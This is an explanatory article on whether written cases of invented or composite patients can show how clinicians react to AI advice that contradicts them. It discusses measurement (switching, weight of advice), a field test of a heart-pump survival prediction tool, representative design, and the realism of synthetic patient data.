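# Can written cases of invented patients show how clinicians respond to conflicting AI advice?

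## Vignettes, synthetic patients and AI advice that contradicts a clinician

A clinical decision-support tool is software that gives a clinician a diagnosis, a prediction or a recommended treatment for a patient. Before a hospital uses such a tool in live care, researchers often test it with vignettes, which are written descriptions of patients, often invented ones. They ask doctors or nurses what they would do for the patient and show them AI output that suggests something different. It is unclear how much the answers reveal about what the same people would do with a real patient. Researchers often have little choice about the method. *Unremarkable AI* (Yang, Steinfeld and Zimmerman, 2019) reports on a prediction tool for heart-pump implants that the researchers took to three US hospitals. None would let them show its output for patients then being considered for the operation, so clinicians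 saw it with an invented patient instead.

Researchers concentrate on disagreement because a tool that agrees with the clinician changes little. If a doctor plans to give fluids and the software recommends fluids, the patient gets fluids either way, though the agreement can make the doctor more confident, as some clinicians reported in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*. Most of the good or harm a tool can do therefore comes from cases where its output conflicts with the clinician's judgment. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) cite tools in real use where clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their first judgment, and patient outcomes did not change.

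Some direct evidence comes from cancer care. *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* compares clinicians' unaided decisions on lung and liver cancers with their decisions after they saw an AI recommendation. The further the unaided decision was from the recommendation, the more clinicians changed their decisions, with rank correlations of 0.53 for lung and 0.60 for liver. These figures probably overstate the AI's influence somewhat, because the gap from the recommendation and the size of the change are both measured from the first decision. A clinician whose first answer was off by chance and whose second was more typical would raise the correlation even if they ignored the AI.

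### What the tools produce, and what counts as a conflict

Yang and colleagues sort the tools by task: diagnosing patients, selecting treatments, and predicting the course of a disease or the result of a treatment. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on which of these programs it regulates as medical devices, contains examples of each. One program lists the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms and test results (a differential diagnosis), another recommends a specific antibiotic, and a third estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. To be exempt from device regulation, a program must, among other conditions, let clinicians review the basis of a recommendation for themselves, which presupposes that they are able to disagree with it.

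AI advice can contradict a clinician more clearly when it recommends an action than when it estimates a risk. "Give this antibiotic" either matches the doctor's plan or it doesn't, but whether a 30% risk of death within a year conflicts with a plan to operate, or not to, depends on what the reader takes 30% to imply. In interviews for *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support in medical emergencies, one clinician faced with a label of medium risk wanted to know "is it recommended, or is it not?" Explicit recommendations raised a different worry, about the legal consequences of departing from advice that would stay in the patient's record.

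In most clinical research, conflicting advice means AI output that points to a different decision from the one the clinician has reached or would reach unaided. The phrase can also describe two AI outputs that contradict each other, which is likely to become more common as hospitals and individual doctors use several systems at once. There is little evidence on this situation. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants made a numerical forecast, saw recommendations from an "enterprise" AI system and a "personal" one, and then forecast again. On average, the final forecast gave a weight of 0.35 to the participant's own first forecast, 0.37 to the enterprise system's recommendation and 0.28 to the personal system's. The participants were not treating patients, and they could compromise by averaging numbers. Many medical decisions don't allow that, such as choosing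 between a diagnosis of pneumonia and one of heart failure.

With chatbots, how often the AI and the clinician disagree depends partly on who goes first. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomized trial from 2025, had an AI give either a first or a second opinion on diagnostic vignettes. In a sample of 58 cases, split evenly between the two arms, the AI's answer included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 3% of the time when the AI went first and 48% of the time when it went second. An AI given the doctor's opinion tends to repeat it, so a test in which the AI goes second will contain fewer disagreements to study.

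### Where the written cases come from

Evans, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Vignette methodologies for studying clinicians' decision-making*, define a vignette as a brief, carefully written description that simulates key features of a real situation, and they recommend 50 to 500 words. Researchers vary some details between readers to test their effect, keep others fixed, and include some only to make the patient believable. In one study they describe, the patient was always 22 years old and always came about mild acne, while the researchers varied the patient's sex and the severity of the depressive symptoms to see when general practitioners would notice the symptoms. Studies of AI advice use the same method but often vary the advice. Other researchers also use the word vignette for pictures, videos and live actors, but here it means a written case.

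Researchers can base a case on a real patient record with the identifying details removed. The case then keeps the untidiness of actual illness and may come with a confirmed diagnosis or a known outcome. However, this method limits researchers to the patients the hospital happened to have.

Clinicians can also build one invented patient from several real ones. The heart-pump cases were made this way because rules barred the use of real patient data, and the clinicians helping the researchers found it very hard to make up a typical patient with dozens of vital signs and test results. They combined elements from former patients and changed the details to disguise them.

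Researchers can also invent the patient. *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, published in September 2026, used narratives written for the study to control the type of decision and the amount of information about the AI without tying the study to any one AI model. Software can also write the case. *Leveraging generative AI to simulate mental healthcare access and utilization* used an AI-generated case instead of a real or composite one for privacy and speed, but acknowledges a loss of unpredictability and emotional nuance. Composite and invented patients both count as synthetic because no such person exists, but a real record with the name removed does not.

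To judge whether the AI was right, researchers need a reference standard, the answer that the study counts as correct. For a real patient, that answer may come from a biopsy or an autopsy, but for an invented patient it can only be the disease the author had in mind or the one a panel of experts agrees on.

### Why researchers use them

Testing how doctors respond to bad advice means giving them bad advice, which is very hard to justify when a patient's treatment depends on it. Evans and colleagues say more generally that experiments on clinical decisions with real clinicians and real patients are often unethical or impossible. In written cases about invented patients, researchers can make the AI's advice wrong whenever they choose. In 12 of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, the researchers wrote the advice themselves, with no working AI behind it.

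A vignette also shows every participant the same patient. On a ward, two doctors who prescribe differently are usually treating different people, and separating the doctor's effect from the patient's takes heavy statistical adjustment. When the cases are identical, the differences come from the doctors, and they can be large. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a 2025 simulation, physicians given the same information prescribed widely varying doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs before seeing any AI output.

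Sheringham, Kuhn and Burt (2021), in *The use of experimental vignette studies to identify drivers of variations*, add that vignettes suit situations that are rare or ethically difficult, which researchers might otherwise wait years to observe. Composite and invented cases also avoid most of the rules on confidential data. Bianchini, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *Surveys in clinical research*, list low cost and ease of use as advantages. Researchers can also assign different versions at random, which lets them attribute a difference in answers to a difference in the text. The paper warns that readers may interpret a static summary differently, and that most of the evidence for the validity of vignettes comes from low-risk conditions. It suggests that basing the case on a real patient reduces the problem.

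### Measuring the response

The simplest measure is agreement, the share of final answers that match the AI's. In the review by Jackson and colleagues, 18 studies measured what clinicians did, and eight of them used agreement. It is a poor measure of how clinicians handle conflict because it also counts cases in which they would have given the same answer alone. Seven studies instead measured switching by recording a decision before the advice and another after it.

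Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) used a before-and-after design in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*. They used real images, not vignettes, but the logic is the same. Thirteen ear specialists and trainees each diagnosed 100 pictures of eardrums, then diagnosed them again three months later with an AI prediction on the screen, which gave 1,300 pairs of readings. The first diagnosis differed from the AI's prediction in 499 pairs, and in 395 of those (79.2%) the second diagnosis matched the AI. Professors followed it 65.8% of the time and senior residents 84.0%.

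A high rate of following AI advice is good or bad depending on who was right. Overreliance is following AI advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting AI advice that is right. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that overreliance is a behavior, whereas trust is a state of mind; a doctor may follow a tool to save time without trusting it much. In the eardrum study, clinicians ended up wrong in 16 of the 395 cases where they adopted the AI's diagnosis and in 71 of the 104 where they rejected it. The AI was right on 95 of the 100 images, so clinicians had very few chances to overrely, which may be why underreliance looks like the larger problem. The task was also easier than practice because Yi and colleagues kept only images on which two specialists had agreed.

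Their data show a problem with before-and-after comparisons. Across the whole study, 46 correct diagnoses turned into wrong ones, and in 33 of these the AI's prediction had matched the first, correct diagnosis. The advice can hardly have caused those 33 errors. Yi and colleagues attribute them to readers' ordinary tendency to judge the same picture differently on different days. The same tendency must explain some of the 395 cases in which clinicians appeared to follow the AI. After three months, many clinicians will also have forgotten their first answer, so they may not have noticed a conflict that appears in the data.

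Switching is a yes-or-no matter, and a lot of medicine consists of amounts. In the intensive-care simulation, physicians changed a dose in 105 of 228 trials after seeing the AI's suggestion, but that count treats a slight adjustment and a complete change of plan alike. For quantities, researchers borrow a measure from the psychology of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

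Suppose a doctor would start a patient on 0.10 micrograms per kilogram per minute of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. The tool recommends 0.30. The doctor settles on 0.15. The doctor has moved 0.05 out of a possible 0.20, so the weight of advice is 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25. Other final doses give other values:

| Final dose | Weight of advice | What the doctor did |
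|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | Ignored the advice |
| 0.15 | 0.25 | Moved a quarter of the way |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | Split the difference |
| 0.30 | 1 | Adopted the advice |
| 0.35 | 1.25 | Went past it |
| 0.05 | −0.25 | Moved away from it |

The last two rows are problematic. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* follows the common practice of setting every value above 1 to 1. It also ignores the sign of each difference, so the doctor who cut the dose to 0.05 scores 0.25, the same as the doctor who raised it to 0.15. Ignoring the sign is a serious flaw in studies of conflict, because a clinician who reacts against the AI looks like one who partly followed it.

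The formula requires an initial judgment. A study that never asked for one can only compare doctors who saw the advice with others who did not, which gives an average shift but doesn't show which individuals disagreed with the advice. If the initial judgment equals the advice, the denominator is zero and the measure is undefined. *Belief Revision and Delusions*, a study of advice-taking in schizophrenia, dropped 2.33% of its answers for that reason. The score can also become very large when the initial judgment is close to the advice. With advice of 0.11 instead of 0.30, the same move from 0.10 to 0.15 would score 5.

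*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* repeats an older observation that a mean weight can hide a mixture of strategies. A mean of 0.25 could come from a group in which every doctor moves a quarter of the way toward the advice, or from one in which one doctor in four adopts it completely and the others ignore it. In the vasopressor example, every doctor in the first group gives 0.15, while a quarter of the patients in the second group get three times the dose their doctor first intended.

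For comparison, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 people, students and non-students, who estimated things like the distance between two cities. People moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested expertise. Bailey and colleagues treat 50% as the rational figure. That makes sense for two independent and equally good estimates, but it doesn't transfer to a clinic, where the right weight depends on whether the doctor or the tool has more information about the patient.

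### How widely medical researchers use vignettes

*Vignette studies of medical choice and judgement* (Bachmann, Mühleisen and colleagues, 2008) found 30 studies from 1983 to 2005 that used structured vignettes to work out how clinicians weigh information, 22 of them about treatment. A typical study gave each participant about 25 cases. Five studies built the cases from patient files, while most took their content from the literature or expert opinion. Only six compared the answers with an outside reference, such as a guideline, patient data or a clinical study. Without such a reference, a study can show that doctors differ but not which of them is right, and a study of AI advice cannot tell overreliance from underreliance. Twenty of the 30 analyzed repeated answers from one person as if they came from different people, which makes results look more certain than they are.

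Sheringham and colleagues searched the literature from 2007 to 2019 for experiments on why patients receive unequal care. They found 21 studies, most of them about ethnicity, and rated ten as good. Only six relied on text, and the others used pictures, video or live interaction.

Research on AI advice has also adopted vignettes, and it too is mostly done away from the ward. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 26 were surveys, 17 were laboratory simulations and only two took place in real clinical settings. Twelve used vignettes, and most of the rest used medical images. The review may slightly understate the share of research done in working hospitals, which often involves small teams, because it excluded studies with fewer than 30 clinicians. That rule removed 222 papers at the last stage of screening.

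## A field test with invented heart-pump patients

Yang and colleagues planned to observe a medical team as it encountered conflicting advice at an ordinary meeting about real patients. Because of the hospitals' restrictions, they ran something closer to a vignette study, and the clinicians explained at length why they couldn't respond to it as they would to their own patients.

### The decision and the tool

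A ventricular assist device (VAD) is a pump that surgeons implant to do part of a failing heart's work. The candidates have end-stage heart failure, and for many who cannot have a transplant the pump offers the only chance of living longer. A decision not to implant usually meant that the patient would die, but in 2019 many patients also died soon after the operation. The odds have improved since then. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Clinical Considerations to Unlock the Potential of LVAD Therapy* (2025), the current pump, HeartMate 3, offers a median survival benefit of more than five years. (An LVAD is a VAD that supports the left side of the heart.)

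The same group's earlier field study at three implant programs had suggested that clinicians would not use a conventional prediction tool. They regarded most candidates as textbook cases and saw no need for a computer's help. They made their decisions on ward rounds, in hallway conversations and in team meetings, hardly ever in front of a screen. Senior cardiologists and surgeons made the decisions, but the people using the computers were mostly nurse practitioners, social workers and coordinators.

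Yang and colleagues therefore put the prediction into the meeting where the whole team reviews candidates, one of the few occasions when senior doctors discuss a decision near a computer. They designed a program to take a patient's information from the electronic record and lay it out as a slide, which would also spare the staff a tedious job. The top right corner had a small line chart of the patient's predicted chance of survival, along with the most likely causes of death.

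The chart was small on purpose, so that when it matched the team's view, as it would in most cases, they could glance at it and move on. When it didn't match, everyone in the room would see the conflict, and the researchers expected this to slow the decision down. They thought the senior physician would feel some pressure to explain the plan, and junior staff could object by pointing at the chart, without claiming to know more than the surgeon.

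Interviews suggested that junior staff would have welcomed this. Nurses and coordinators said they hesitated to contradict physicians, who they believed had incentives to implant pumps in more patients and in sicker ones. Some had gradually withdrawn from the decisions. They saw the slide as a formal way to make a point that otherwise sounded like one person's opinion. In such a meeting, a conflicting prediction could matter mainly because a nurse can cite it when disagreeing with a physician. A researcher who shows a vignette to one doctor at a time would not see this effect.

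### What the hospitals allowed

The three hospitals differed in size, from about 40 implants a year to more than 100. Staff at all three felt that slides about current candidates could affect a life-and-death decision, so the researchers could show only the composite cases. The doctors were too busy to look at more than one version of the design, so the researchers could not revise it and test it again.

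At each hospital the researchers first interviewed the nurses and other non-physician staff and adjusted the slide to local practice where necessary. They then recruited a senior physician as a confederate, who checked the design for obvious mismatches and presented the case at the team's meeting with the chart on display. The researchers watched the discussion and interviewed the rest of the team afterwards. Only hospital C allowed every step. Hospital B did not let outsiders observe its meeting, and at hospital A the researchers did not interview all the physicians and surgeons. In total they interviewed 17 implant clinicians, nine of them senior cardiologists or surgeons, for at least an hour each, and saw the slides presented in two meetings.

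They also interviewed six physicians from other fields, including pediatric surgery, orthopedics and obstetrics, to find out whether the design might work elsewhere. These physicians confirmed that teams in many specialties hold similar meetings about last-resort treatments. This suggests that a meeting slide could be useful outside heart surgery, but it doesn't show whether doctors in those fields would struggle with invented patients.

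Like the patient, the prediction was invented. The researchers used a prototype instead of a working model, partly so they could easily try out and adjust different outputs.

The two meetings were also very different. Hospital A's team met around a 40-seat table in an old boardroom, seated by rank, and only people near the head of the table joined the discussion. The projected text was too small for most of the others to read, and they worked from bulky printouts. At hospital C most people could read the screen, many more of them spoke, and everyone present voted on each patient.

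### Silence, and three readings of one chart

A long, awkward silence followed every presentation of an invented case. Clinicians said they had no experience making this decision from data on paper alone. Physicians described the data in a meeting as a stand-in for the patient, and said they needed to see the patient "as a whole" by looking at, talking to and caring for them. Social workers said they had not met the patient or spoken to the family. A surgeon at hospital B said that a very sick but highly motivated patient can do better than a less sick, less motivated one, and that such things, which the surgeon judged by "the eyeball tests," are hard to capture in data.

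All participants saw the same two cases with the same survival predictions, but they disagreed about what the predictions implied. Some concluded that an implant would not work ("VAD is futile here"). Others took the same chart as a reason to implant immediately, before the patient got worse. A few said it was meaningless because every candidate's curve would look like that. Yang and colleagues don't say how many people held each view, so the study shows that some specialists read the predictions in these ways but not how common each reading is.

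The chart may explain part of the disagreement. The predictions described survival after an implant, but a doctor deciding whether to operate also needs to know how the patient would do without one. Suppose a chart gives a 40% chance of surviving a year with the pump. If the patient's chance on drugs alone is 60%, the operation is a mistake, and if it is 10%, the operation quadruples the chance of survival. Two doctors who accept the 40% can reach opposite decisions because they assume different chances of survival without the pump. The paper does not report what participants assumed about this, so it is unclear whether that happened here.

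A clinician who reads the curve as a sign of futility would see it as contradicting a plan to operate, while one who reads it as a sign of urgency would see it as supporting that plan. The chart is therefore hard to use as a test of conflicting advice, because a researcher could not label the case as a disagreement in advance.

The timing also confused people. One slide gave a life expectancy of 21 days if the team implanted the pump "now," but the team would almost never operate on the day of the meeting. One participant asked whether they could simply wait if the patient was going to die 21 days after the operation.

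With no real patient to discuss, participants asked where the prediction came from. Explaining the data and the method took a long time, especially with clinicians who knew statistics. When participants learned that no clinical trial had validated the model, they suggested that the researchers were wasting their time. Some physicians considered it unethical to discuss an unvalidated model at all and compared it to "looking at a crystal ball." They wanted a model that had been published in a good journal and then shown to work on patients at several centers, including their own.

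The clinicians also asked questions that a validated model might not answer. They wanted to know whether the predicted deaths would happen despite the team's best efforts, and which risk factors they could change, since they might be able to treat a problem and operate later. A predictive model doesn't answer the second question, because a feature that helps predict death need not cause it. The researchers compared this to seeing people carry umbrellas, which is a good sign of rain, though taking the umbrellas away won't keep it dry. Clinicians agreed that the distinction mattered, but in conversation they seemed to expect any proper statistical model to have dealt with it already.

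The decision depends partly on factors other than the patient's condition. Surgeons talked about their O/E ratio, the number of their patients who died divided by the number of deaths a risk model predicted. If the model predicts ten deaths and 12 patients die, the ratio is 1.2. Insurers and Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, look at this figure. One surgeon said that after several bad outcomes the team has to take lower-risk patients for a while before it can accept another difficult one. A surgeon might therefore turn down a patient whom the software rates favorably because the previous few patients did badly. An invented patient cannot affect anyone's ratio, so a surgeon reading a case on a slide can recommend a risky operation without that concern.

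Much of the feedback was positive. No interviewee objected to having a prediction in the meeting. Senior physicians, who had seen about a hundred cases, liked the idea of an occasional correction from a system that drew on thousands, and of being slowed down only when necessary. But nobody had yet used the tool on a patient, and Yang and colleagues concluded that they could not tell whether their chart would have slowed anyone down.

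### The chicken-and-egg problem

The clinicians could not decide from paper data, and the researchers considered this the biggest barrier to learning how the clinicians would respond to a conflicting prediction. They speculated that clinicians need to see one of their own patients to judge such a tool properly. They also found that a group could not hold a real discussion without a working model it trusted.

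These requirements are circular. Clinicians would not engage with the design until someone had validated the model on future patients, but the researchers thought such validation required a design that had already proved effective. They suspected that the same would happen with other high-stakes decisions. The second requirement seems weaker, because a hospital can compare the model's predictions with outcomes without showing the predictions to the people treating the patients. That would establish whether the model is accurate, but not how doctors react when it disagrees with them.

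Design researchers still have trouble getting access to hospitals. *Sensemaking Through Making* (2025) recommends that designers work with synthetic datasets and a simulated medical system, partly because clinicians are busy and hospital data are too sensitive for exploratory work.

Clinicians did eventually accept a prediction tool for this same decision. The HeartMate 3 Risk Score estimates a patient's survival from six preoperative measurements, including age, blood sodium and the size of the left ventricle. Physicians at the Cleveland Clinic, a large US hospital, use it to help select patients, according to the clinic's *Refining Patient Selection for LVAD Therapy*. In *A Multi-site Study of Clinician Perspectives*, Dexter, Kostick-Quenet and Blumenthal-Barby (2025) followed the score from design into live use at six centers, through 76 interviews with 34 cardiologists and nurse coordinators.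 Two of the three researchers belong to the group that built the decision-support system around the score, and the participating physicians had signed up as its champions, so the study relied on people who already favored it.

The physicians at first doubted the score. One wanted to see it revalidated several times, and another thought the underlying registry was too coarse. A validation study in a respected cardiology journal did not remove their doubts. They became more willing to use the score after colleagues they respected endorsed it at conferences, and after several months of use most of them called it accurate. They could hardly have checked this themselves in that time, because the tool predicts survival at one and two years.

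The study also shows how the ethical objection can reverse. The clinicians in 2019 thought it unethical to discuss an unvalidated prediction. When Dexter and colleagues considered a randomized trial of the HeartMate 3 score's effect on patients' decisions, their partner physicians warned that withholding the score from some patients would be unethical. Researchers may have only a short period to run a controlled test, after clinicians stop objecting to a tool and before they insist on it.

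### What could have caused the silence

The study does not establish that clinicians are unable to respond to conflicting advice about invented patients, partly because it never produced a clear conflict. Yang and colleagues do not report asking anyone for a decision before showing the chart. Many participants said they could not reach one from the slide, so they had no judgment of their own for the prediction to contradict. The researchers could not have calculated measures that depend on an initial answer, such as switching or the weight of advice.

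Several possible causes were also present at once. The information was on paper, the patient did not exist, nobody had validated the prediction, and in the two meetings clinicians had to react in front of colleagues and superiors. The experience of other heart-pump teams helps a little in separating these:

| Situation | Patient | Prediction | Setting | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, hospitals A and C | Composite | Unvalidated prototype | Team meeting | Silence, then questions about the model |
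| Yang and colleagues, hospital B | Composite | Unvalidated prototype | Private interviews | Objection that data miss the "eyeball tests" |
| Hospital C, before the study | Real, current | Nationally validated model | Team meeting | Used for a year, then dropped |
| Dexter and colleagues, six centers | Real, current | Published and validated score | Patient education sessions | Early doubts, later acceptance by most |

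The public setting cannot be the whole explanation, since the surgeon who talked about eyeball tests worked at hospital B, where the slides were never shown at a meeting. Paper alone is also an unlikely explanation, because hospital A's team discussed real candidates from printouts every week. The difference is probably that those meetings, unlike the test, included someone who had examined the patient and could answer questions.

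Hospital C offers the closest comparison. Before the study, its cardiologists had chosen a model that had been through five randomized trials, and a nurse practitioner entered each patient's data so the team could see the prediction in its meeting. The team stopped using the model after a year, when two journal articles reported that the models were "horribly mis-calibrated," meaning the predicted risks did not match how often patients actually died. The team had therefore been able to include a prediction in its discussions of real patients, but it fell silent when the patient was invented. Because the earlier model had also been through trials and the prototype had not, the comparison cannot show which difference mattered. The paper also does not report what the team did during that year when the model disagreed with it.

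The hospital's bad experience may also have made its staff more suspicious of the next model, with some reason. *Cardiac Health Risk Stratification System (CHRiSS)* tested an older heart-pump score, the HMRS, on a national registry. The HMRS predicted that 25% to 29% of its high-risk patients would die, but 14.6% did, a slightly lower rate than in the medium-risk group. It scored 60.3% at distinguishing patients who would die within 90 days from those who would not, on a scale where guessing gives 50%. The developers of a competing model ran the test, and Yang and colleagues do not name the model that hospital C had used.

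The researchers thought the invented patients partly caused the shift from discussing the patient to questioning the model. The later study makes this less certain, because physicians there raised similar doubts about a published score meant for their own patients. Skepticism about a new model seems common whether or not the patient is real. A working tool may still change how clinicians handle a disagreement once they look into it. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026), 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians used a working system that let them inspect the data behind each prediction. When the evidence looked plausible, disagreements often led them to reflect on the case.

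An invented case may contain data that look wrong to an expert, or the expert may know that nobody's life depends on the answer. Researchers can now separate these two problems to some extent. In *Synthetic Hospital*, Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026) built patient records from medical exam questions and asked physicians to tell them from real charts. The physicians were right 53% of the time, close to guessing. With cases that good, a researcher could vary what clinicians believe about a patient while keeping the data the same. The 2019 paper does not report when the people in the two meetings learned that the patients were not real.

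The evidence from the meetings is thin. Silence after a few presentations in two rooms could have ordinary causes, especially at hospital A, where most people could not read the screen and did not normally speak. The interviews are more informative because people at different hospitals gave compatible explanations, but they are still accounts of what clinicians believed they needed. Yang and colleagues did not observe the same clinicians deciding about real patients with and without a prediction, so they could not check whether seeing the patient changed or improved the decision.

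The eyeball tests might do poorly in such a check. The American College of Cardiology cites recent registry analyses in which patients' psychosocial risk and social support did not predict how long they survived with the pump, particularly among younger patients. These are among the things a social worker learns by meeting the patient and the family. They differ somewhat from the motivation the surgeon had in mind, and the analyses measure survival, whereas nurses at the three hospitals worried more about quality of life. The registry also follows people who received a pump, so it reveals little about the patients whom surgeons saw and turned down.

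## What a written case leaves out, and how that could bias the result

The heart-pump clinicians complained both that they could not see the patient and that the patient did not exist. A researcher can fix either problem without fixing the other.

| | Invented patient | Real patient |
|---|---|---|
| On paper | Vignette about a made-up or composite person | Vignette taken from a real record |
| In person | Actor trained to present an illness | Ordinary care |

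Clinicians reading a written case lack evidence they would normally get from the patient. Even if the case is copied from a real record, they can't watch the patient walk across the room. Inventing the patient creates other problems, because the evidence may not fit together and a wrong answer has no consequences. These problems can arise even when someone is there to examine. A doctor can question an actor trained to present a fixed illness (a standardized patient), but the actor can't produce a failing heart on an ultrasound scan.

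### Evidence from the bedside

A vignette can describe what a clinician would see at the bedside, but readers may interpret the same words differently. Cancer doctors use the ECOG performance status, a scale from 0 (fully active) to 4 (confined to bed), to judge whether a patient is fit for treatment. In *How do clinicians rate patient's performance status using the ECOG performance scale?*, Datta, Ghosal and colleagues (2019) asked 72 doctors and nurses at a cancer hospital in Kolkata to rate 12 invented patients from written descriptions. Three oncologists who had helped write the cases agreed on the correct ratings. Depending on the case, between 19.4% and 56.9% of the clinicians gave the correct rating. The scale itself causes some of this disagreement. Datta and colleagues cite an earlier study of 100 actual patients in which physicians' ECOG ratings matched 59% of the time.

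An invented example shows how an impression missing from the written case can change a clinician's response to advice. Suppose the chart gives even odds that a treatment will help, and an AI tool advises against it. The strength of that advice as evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how often the tool advises against treatment in patients whom the treatment would help, divided by how often it does so in patients whom it wouldn't. If the ratio is 1/3, multiplying the odds of 1:1 by it gives 1:3, or a 25% chance that the treatment will help.

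The clinician treats whenever the treatment has at least a 40% chance of working, which is reasonable if a useless treatment does two-thirds as much harm as a successful one does good. In the written case, the clinician first estimates a 50% chance and would treat, then sees the AI's advice, lowers the estimate to 25%, and decides not to. A researcher would record that the clinician yielded to the AI.

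At the bedside, the same clinician notices that the patient looks strong. Suppose this impression is three times as common in patients the treatment helps as in those it doesn't, and is independent of the AI's advice once we know whether the treatment would help. The odds that the treatment will help then rise from 1:3 back to 1:1, a 50% chance, and the clinician overrides the AI. If the patient instead looks frail, and that impression is one third as common in patients the treatment helps, the odds fall to 1:9, a 10% chance.

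| Situation | Chance before advice | Chance after advice | Clinician who treats at 40% | Clinician who treats at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On paper | 50% | 25% | Yields | Overrides |
| Bedside, patient looks strong | 75% | 50% | Overrides | Overrides |
| Bedside, patient looks frail | 25% | 10% | No conflict, would not have treated anyway | Yields |

The last column is there because the bias can go in either direction. A clinician with a 40% threshold follows the AI's advice in the written case but never at the bedside, while one with a 20% threshold follows it only at the bedside, when the patient looks frail. Both give the AI the same weight throughout, so it would be a mistake to read the written results as a measure of their trust in the tool.

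The example assumes independence, but if a nurse has already recorded the patient's frailty and the tool uses that note, the doctor's impression adds less and the paper test loses less. The ratio of 3 may also be too high. If surgeons' "eyeball tests" predict little, a surgeon who restores the odds to even at the bedside is making a mistake that the paper test would have prevented.

### Brunswik's representative design

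The psychologist Egon Brunswik, who died in 1955, developed the general theory behind the clinicians' complaint. He argued that people use imperfect cues to infer things they cannot observe, and learn from experience which cues go together and how well each one predicts. A doctor does this with a patient's color, breathing and blood tests. If an experimenter breaks the usual links between the cues, participants' answers show how they cope with the experiment, which may differ from how they work. Brunswik therefore wanted researchers to sample situations as carefully as they sample people, so that results would extend to situations like those in the sample. He called this method representative design.

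Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, describe Brunswik's 1944 study of how people judge size. Over four weeks, an experimenter followed a student through her daily routine, stopped her at random moments in 180 situations and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. Brunswik accused his colleagues of a double standard because they worried about which people they recruited but generalized freely from a few situations. By his reasoning, a study that shows four vignettes to 500 doctors has a sample of four patients.

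Kenneth Hammond, a former student of Brunswik's, looked for a more practical approach. Researchers could draw real cases from the environment, or they could build artificial ones with the same formal properties: the number of cues, their values and how often each occurs, how the cues correlate, and how well each predicts the outcome. In a 1987 study, Hammond's group had 21 highway engineers judge the safety of 40 roads described by ten cues, most of them taken from highway department records. By Hammond's reasoning, an invented patient is acceptable as long as the data relate to one another as they do in real patients.

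Researchers who admired Brunswik's idea seldom carried it out. Dhami and colleagues found 42 studies in the Brunswik tradition that used invented cases, and 33 of them (79%) combined the cues factorially, pairing every value of one cue with every value of the others. This makes it easy to separate the effect of each cue statistically, but it can also produce unrealistic cases, such as a pregnant 80-year-old in a design that crosses age with pregnancy. None of the 33 studies screened out such cases.

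It is less clear whether this changes the results. Dhami and colleagues found nine studies that compared judgments of representative and unrepresentative cases, with mixed findings. Livestock experts seemed to use nine to 11 features when they rated invented pigs on paper, but fewer than three when they rated pigs in photographs. General practitioners, however, weighted cues about the same in 50 invented cases as in videotaped consultations. These comparisons usually changed several things at once, and the researchers analyzed them in different ways.

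Research on overconfidence provides stronger evidence. Psychologists had often asked people questions such as which of two cities is larger, and found that people were more confident than they should have been. Much of this apparent flaw in judgment came from the way researchers chose the questions. In one experiment, participants answered 52.9% of a selected set of questions correctly, with an average confidence of 66.7%. When the researchers instead drew pairs of German cities at random, participants got 71.7% right, with an average confidence of 70.8%. A review of 130 datasets found the same pattern.

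The same thing could happen with overreliance, because an AI recommendation is also a cue, and clinicians learn how reliable it is. Suppose a tool is right 90% of the time on the ward and a doctor follows it whenever in doubt. The doctor will be wrong in 10% of those cases, which may be better than the doctor would do alone. In a vignette study where half the advice is wrong, the same habit produces errors in half the cases and looks like serious overreliance. Researchers include this much wrong advice because they would otherwise need many cases to observe a few errors. Screening researchers face a similar problem because cancer is rare among the women they screen. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* used the mammograms of 220 women, with more cancers than routine screening would find. Such a study can show how readers handle a suspicious image,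 but their overall error rates are specific to that mix of cases.

### Generated patients

Software can now produce thousands of synthetic patients, which could solve the problem of having only four. But it can combine individually believable values in unrealistic ways. *Synthetic data in medical research* illustrates this with birth weight and length of pregnancy. Low-fidelity data contain believable values for each but, unlike high-fidelity data, lose the association between them, so a four-kilogram baby might appear at 28 weeks.

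Synthea, a widely used open-source generator, takes patients through simulated illnesses according to clinical guidelines and published statistics. Chen, Chun and colleagues (2019), in *The validity of synthetic clinical data*, checked 1.2 million synthetic residents of Massachusetts against real figures. Age and sex were close, and so was the share of adults with high blood pressure, at about 31% compared with 33% nationally. (Weight was not, as the synthetic residents were much heavier.) What happened to the patients afterwards was often unrealistic:

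| Measure | Synthetic residents | Real Massachusetts patients |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure under control after a diagnosis of hypertension | 0% (0 of 241,311) | 74.5% |
| Complications after a hip or knee replacement | 0% (0 of 207) | 2.9% |
| Death within 30 days of admission for a flare-up of chronic lung disease | 0.7% (3 of 409) | 7.0% |

Chen and colleagues think the main cause is that Synthea did not model departures from standard care. This would be a serious gap in a study of conflicting advice, since clinicians and software probably disagree most about patients who don't fit the guideline. The 2019 test covered only four measures.

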